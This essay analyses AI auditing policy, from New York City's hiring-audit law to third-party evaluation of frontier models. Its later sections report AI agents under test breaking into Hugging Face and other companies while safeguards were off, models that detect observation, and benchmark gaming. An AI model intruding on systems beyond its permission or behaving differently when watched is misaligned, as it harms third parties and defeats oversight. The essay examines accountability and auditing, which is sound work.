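Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months of New York City's Local Law 144, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit, so the figure does not give a compliance rate. The New York State Comptroller's office produced more damaging evidence when it audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, a period given in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law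 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office called the enforcement "ineffective". State auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

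Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva cite the law as a warning in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). They write that the city seems to have defined its scope too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. The Comptroller's findings point to weak enforcement as a second cause, which would have limited a broader audit too. Strict enforcement of the existing law would have led employers to publish more ratios, but it would not have required them to improve those ratios. The law scored well on both of Bogen's scales because it used a precise metric and outside auditors, but it gave employers little reason to change.

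New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since called for a wider study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

### Can assurance become a profession?

Any audit law also depends on competent auditors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines whether AI assurance could become a profession. Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. For this joint study, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and CDT interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025, including auditors, model evaluators, and experts from standards bodies and training firms.

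The interviewees agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that a team needs technical, legal and risk management skills. They disagreed about what assurance involves. Some with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal process with defined consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for their services. One interviewee thought only about a fifth of the methods for evaluating AI agents overlapped with those for existing generative models.

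Nearly everyone wanted shared standards, but many distrusted the existing ones. An auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by doing either "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount. Many thought New York's impact ratio was a poor proxy for a tool's risks, though some believed even a flawed law got companies used to outside checks.

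Most interviewees also favoured certifying assessors, and many suggested their own organisation should do it. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public body, people with other interests could capture the field. Regulation can also favour the largest firms. One interviewee said the EU's audit rules for big online platforms were so demanding that the work had mostly gone to the four biggest consultancies.

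The interviewees expected regulation and commercial demand to contribute most to building the profession. *Going pro?* uses car safety to illustrate both. Volvo introduced the three-point seatbelt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and published evidence that the belt worked, and other manufacturers followed. But British drivers did not have to wear seatbelts until 1983. In 2015, US regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

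Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different skills, and standards for particular industries alongside general ones. They also advise assurance providers to show clients how the service helps their business. This advice will work best for harms that cost the client money. A cancer detector that misses tumours in older women is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so its maker has a reason to pay for an assessment that would reveal the problem. But an employer may never notice a cost from a hiring tool that shuts out people who stammer.

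The interviews are good evidence of disagreement within the field but weaker evidence that a profession would make AI safer, since many interviewees sell assurance or training. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees' incentives may conflict with the field's aims. Two months later, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology addressed the same question in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which considers how to support a high-quality assurance market.

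### Outside assessment of frontier models

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that by autumn 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. Much of the new interest concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals would have outsiders audit particular uses or certify models. Others would set up a single testing organisation, have a government body approve systems before release, or place evaluators inside AI companies.

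Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva responded on 15 September with two articles on third-party assessment, which they define as testing, evaluation, audit or verification by someone other than a system's developer or deployer. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy & Technology's explainer, they say that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other kinds of expertise, but that reliable tests remain very hard to build. In the companion article, they set out eight conditions for effective assessment and warn that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

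Bogen made a similar case to a reporter that day, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Bogen listed four:

- standards for measurement
- channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks
- a requirement to fix deficiencies
- a clear allocation of responsibilities

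New York's hiring law set a standard metric and required employers to publish the results. It did not require them to fix a bad ratio, and it left them to judge whether the law covered them. Of the four items, mandatory fixes would probably have made the most difference, if the city had enforced them.

As of mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, supported by OpenAI. It would require frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work. This would give evaluators much better access than academics usually get and let them examine a model before its release. But requiring companies to admit evaluators would not by itself oblige them to fix what the evaluators find or delay a launch. It also would not settle what evaluators should measure, a problem reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is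 not evidence* (2026).

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece from November, Desai (2026) argued that a White House deal on AI had a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Bogen's 2025 report suggests accreditation and professional standards as partial answers. Desai has a commercial interest in the question, as the head of a company that sells accredited AI assurance, but New York's experience suggests that auditors do need oversight.

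The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to use evaluators they do not own, govern or have other significant business with. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These terms closely match Bogen's suggestions for stronger independence, and CDT is a member of the Forum.

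In the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the members are independent enough. Many of them, though not CDT, grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and Bak-Coleman describes close ties between evaluators and the industry. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the Forum's detailed standard for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers, and for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

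An evaluator may soften a report for fear that the company will not invite it back, and disclosure cannot solve this problem. Bogen had raised a similar worry about auditors who hope for future work. Meta's settlement over housing ads offers one way to reduce the pressure. Meta could propose its outside reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose someone else. The settlement also specified what information Meta had to hand over and let the court settle disputes, so the reviewer's access did not depend on Meta's goodwill.

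## How does this view relate to AI safety?

In the 2024 guide, Bogen and Winecoff write that sociotechnical harms "are not distinct from safety considerations", and they want social scientists on AI safety teams as well as product teams. Lazar and Nelson had already objected to treating the two separately in *Science* in 2023. They complained that the big AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems while reportedly spending heavily on AI safety research. They thought that research's technical agenda was too narrow and called for a sociotechnical one.

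### What safety depends on

One view is that safety is a property of the model itself. On this view, if a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, its developer should test whether the model can break into a well-defended network, and whether it ever tries to without instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly follows this view. It covers three areas where a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

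Another view is that safety depends on how people use the model. A hospital could use it to repair its network, and a criminal gang could use the same model to shut the hospital down. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues keep the capability tests but add evaluations of how people interact with a system and how it affects society. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea had support inside a frontier company before the guide appeared.

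A wider view also includes how the developer manages its own work. If an engineer notices the model probing a network it should leave alone, the outcome may depend on whether the engineer can stop the test and whether managers will delay a launch to find out what happened.

Bogen holds this wider view. She and Winecoff want quantitative tests of the model, but they also tell companies to assess how "organizational processes and incentives" help or hinder risk management, during both development and deployment. They even treat working conditions as a safety matter, because poorly paid or unsupported data labellers could make a model less accurate and less safe.

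However, nearly all the guide's examples end with a product that people outside the company use or are subject to. In these examples, the developer's organisation matters because it affects what reaches the public. The same reasoning applies to an accident inside a laboratory, but Bogen and Winecoff do not discuss one.

### Catastrophic risk and civil rights

In September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who wanted better ways to test what frontier models can do.

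In their explainer that month, Bogen, Gueorguieva and O'Shaughnessy noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI, and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, Broadband Breakfast reports. They also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a frontier model for help with weapons and hacking, and finds nothing alarming. A city then uses the model to flag benefit claims for fraud, and it wrongly flags people whose working hours vary weekly. The evaluator did everything the scheme required, and city officials may have taken the clean report as a sign the model was safe for their purpose.

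Lawmakers have a similar focus. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of US state bills and rules abroad, found that frontier AI rules repeatedly call for developers to identify dangerous capabilities and prevent catastrophic outcomes. This focus leaves a gap only where other laws are weak. An employer that uses a frontier model to screen applicants must still obey discrimination law, but New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that such protection can be weak in practice.

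Company research may have narrowed too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. The companies' papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing before deployment, with less attention to what happens afterwards. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies study, because a company may prefer not to publish evidence that its product harms people.

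Before the guide came out, CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), addressed to the US commerce secretary, had already raised concerns about NIST's attention to "more speculative AI harms". The letter is an institutional position and not evidence of Bogen's own view. The word "speculative" is also less apt now, given the cyberattacks that AI agents carried out in 2026.

Groups outside the industry are also concerned about catastrophe. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted Congress to act on child safety in chatbots, but did not make this one of their minimum demands.

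There is a reasonable case for that order of priority, because nobody can undo mass casualties. A city can restore a benefit it wrongly stopped, though perhaps not before the claimant has lost a home. The case is weaker if legislators pass the first law and never return to the rest.

Bogen joined a panel on catastrophic risk in Washington on 1 December 2026, alongside representatives of OpenAI, Comcast and Reflection AI. The panellists warned that AI could make attacks on critical infrastructure faster and harder to stop, according to *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026). They also discussed the possibility of artificial superintelligence. Keith attributes the warning to the panel as a whole, so the article is weak evidence of what Bogen thinks about either danger.

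### How broad should a safety team's job be?

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. It also said it might release a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Goldman and Kahn (2025) asked Bogen about the changes for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

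Bogen welcomed OpenAI's openness about how it manages risk. But she said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing them. She also objected to the focus on "frontier" models in OpenAI's framework, because companies had used technical definitions of the word to avoid publishing safety evaluations. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

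These remarks were about dropped categories and missing reports, but the tests themselves also drew criticism at about the same time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. OpenAI insisted that it still put safety first and pointed to its automated tools.

Later events support Bogen's worry about priorities. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. People who fear catastrophe and people who work on civil rights both want companies to keep their promises even when doing so becomes expensive.

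OpenAI had a serious argument for dropping persuasion, though. It said many of the risks needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level" and did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than helping someone make a chemical weapon.

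OpenAI's argument is awkward for Bogen's side because it is partly sociotechnical. If the harm from persuasive AI depends on elections, media and audiences, a company can argue that laboratory tests would reveal little and that society should deal with the problem. Bogen's approach would instead keep the laboratory tests and add research on real use, which someone would have to fund.

A broad remit can also be too much for a small team. If six evaluators have three weeks before launch to examine a model for risks from bioweapons, hacking, discrimination, addiction and election interference, they may cover all five badly. The answer is probably to divide the work between teams or organisations, so that weapons specialists don't also have to become experts on housing discrimination. Somebody then has to check that every important risk is assigned to someone and that the teams share their findings.

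### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the tests. The incident led to investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

Some accounts emphasise the model's behaviour. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) reported that the model "went rogue" and attacked on its own, and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive calling the incident "very weird and unprecedented". On this reading, the incident is alarming because a model attacked an outside company without its developer intending it to.

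Others blame OpenAI's managers. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, calls the incident "a sequence of poor decisions made by humans" and accuses AI companies of using science fiction language to make engineering failures sound mysterious. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, raise the legal concern that investigators who concentrate on what the model did may end up "building the company's defense for it".

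There is good evidence that OpenAI's conduct mattered. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have triggered a faster response. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Dinesh notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the missing safeguards would have detected the intrusions.

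But the model mattered too. If OpenAI had run the same tests with the same safeguards off on a model too weak to break into anything, Hugging Face would have been fine. Dinesh goes too far in writing that these systems "have no agency of their own" and that the risks come from human actions. An engineer deciding which safeguards to turn off has to predict the model's behaviour, whatever we call it, and that requires testing the model.

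Such tests are getting harder to run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators now have to work out how a model that detects it is being observed would behave outside the test. They can't find this out by interviewing the developer's staff or consulting the public.

These readings come from other writers, and Bogen and Winecoff published their guide two years before the incident. Their advice on studying a product among its users would not have helped much, because the model had no public users yet. Hugging Face was not a customer, so a conventional list of people the product might affect could easily have left it out. The guide's advice to look at incentives and at how information passes between teams is more useful here. An outsider could have asked who received the early warnings and whether any of them had the authority to stop the tests.

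The problem may extend beyond one company. According to Dinesh, Google disclosed that agents running on its Gemini models broke into three companies during testing. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". An assessment that begins when a product goes on sale would come too late to address these problems.

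### Auditing the company as well as the model

Six months before the incident, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can lead to harm even if the company never releases it. They want auditors to examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, including how it uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and treat the result as a judgement on the whole system or company.

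Brundage and colleagues' proposals come very close to Bogen's position. They would let auditors see governance records, interview staff, and choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Much of this matches Bogen's 2025 suggestions for more independent assessment.

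Brundage and colleagues would grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second level soon for the leading developers. They say the top two are not yet feasible. An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them change, for example if a company turned off safeguards that were on during the audit.

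The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena". The last category includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, so it reaches well beyond mass-casualty risks. The examples in the proposal's summary don't include discrimination. An auditor could count a biased hiring tool as unintended behaviour that harms third parties, but might also overlook it. Bogen would presumably want discrimination to be listed.

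Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR, a research group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, but wrote in a personal capacity. Auditors normally check a claim against evidence or a standard, but Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

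Cotra still wants outside investigators to work inside the companies, but more like scientists than accountants. They would form hypotheses about how control might fail, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. In Bogen's terms, this is close to an exploratory assessment.

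Brundage and colleagues have less confidence in publication. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret, so the public might see a summary while the company's board gets the full report. Cotra accepts some redactions but worries that outsiders who see only the verdict cannot tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. The unanswered questions about HireVue's audit report give some support to Cotra's worry.

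Bogen and her co-authors express doubts about reliable tests in the Center for Democracy & Technology explainer, which shows that they partly agree with Cotra about the science. But the mandatory fixes Bogen wants are hard to enforce without agreement on what counts as a deficiency. A regulator can point to a hiring tool's low impact ratio and order a change, but there is no equivalent number for loss of control. A regulator could still require a company to investigate early warnings and to pause a test when its agents start attacking somebody else's computers.
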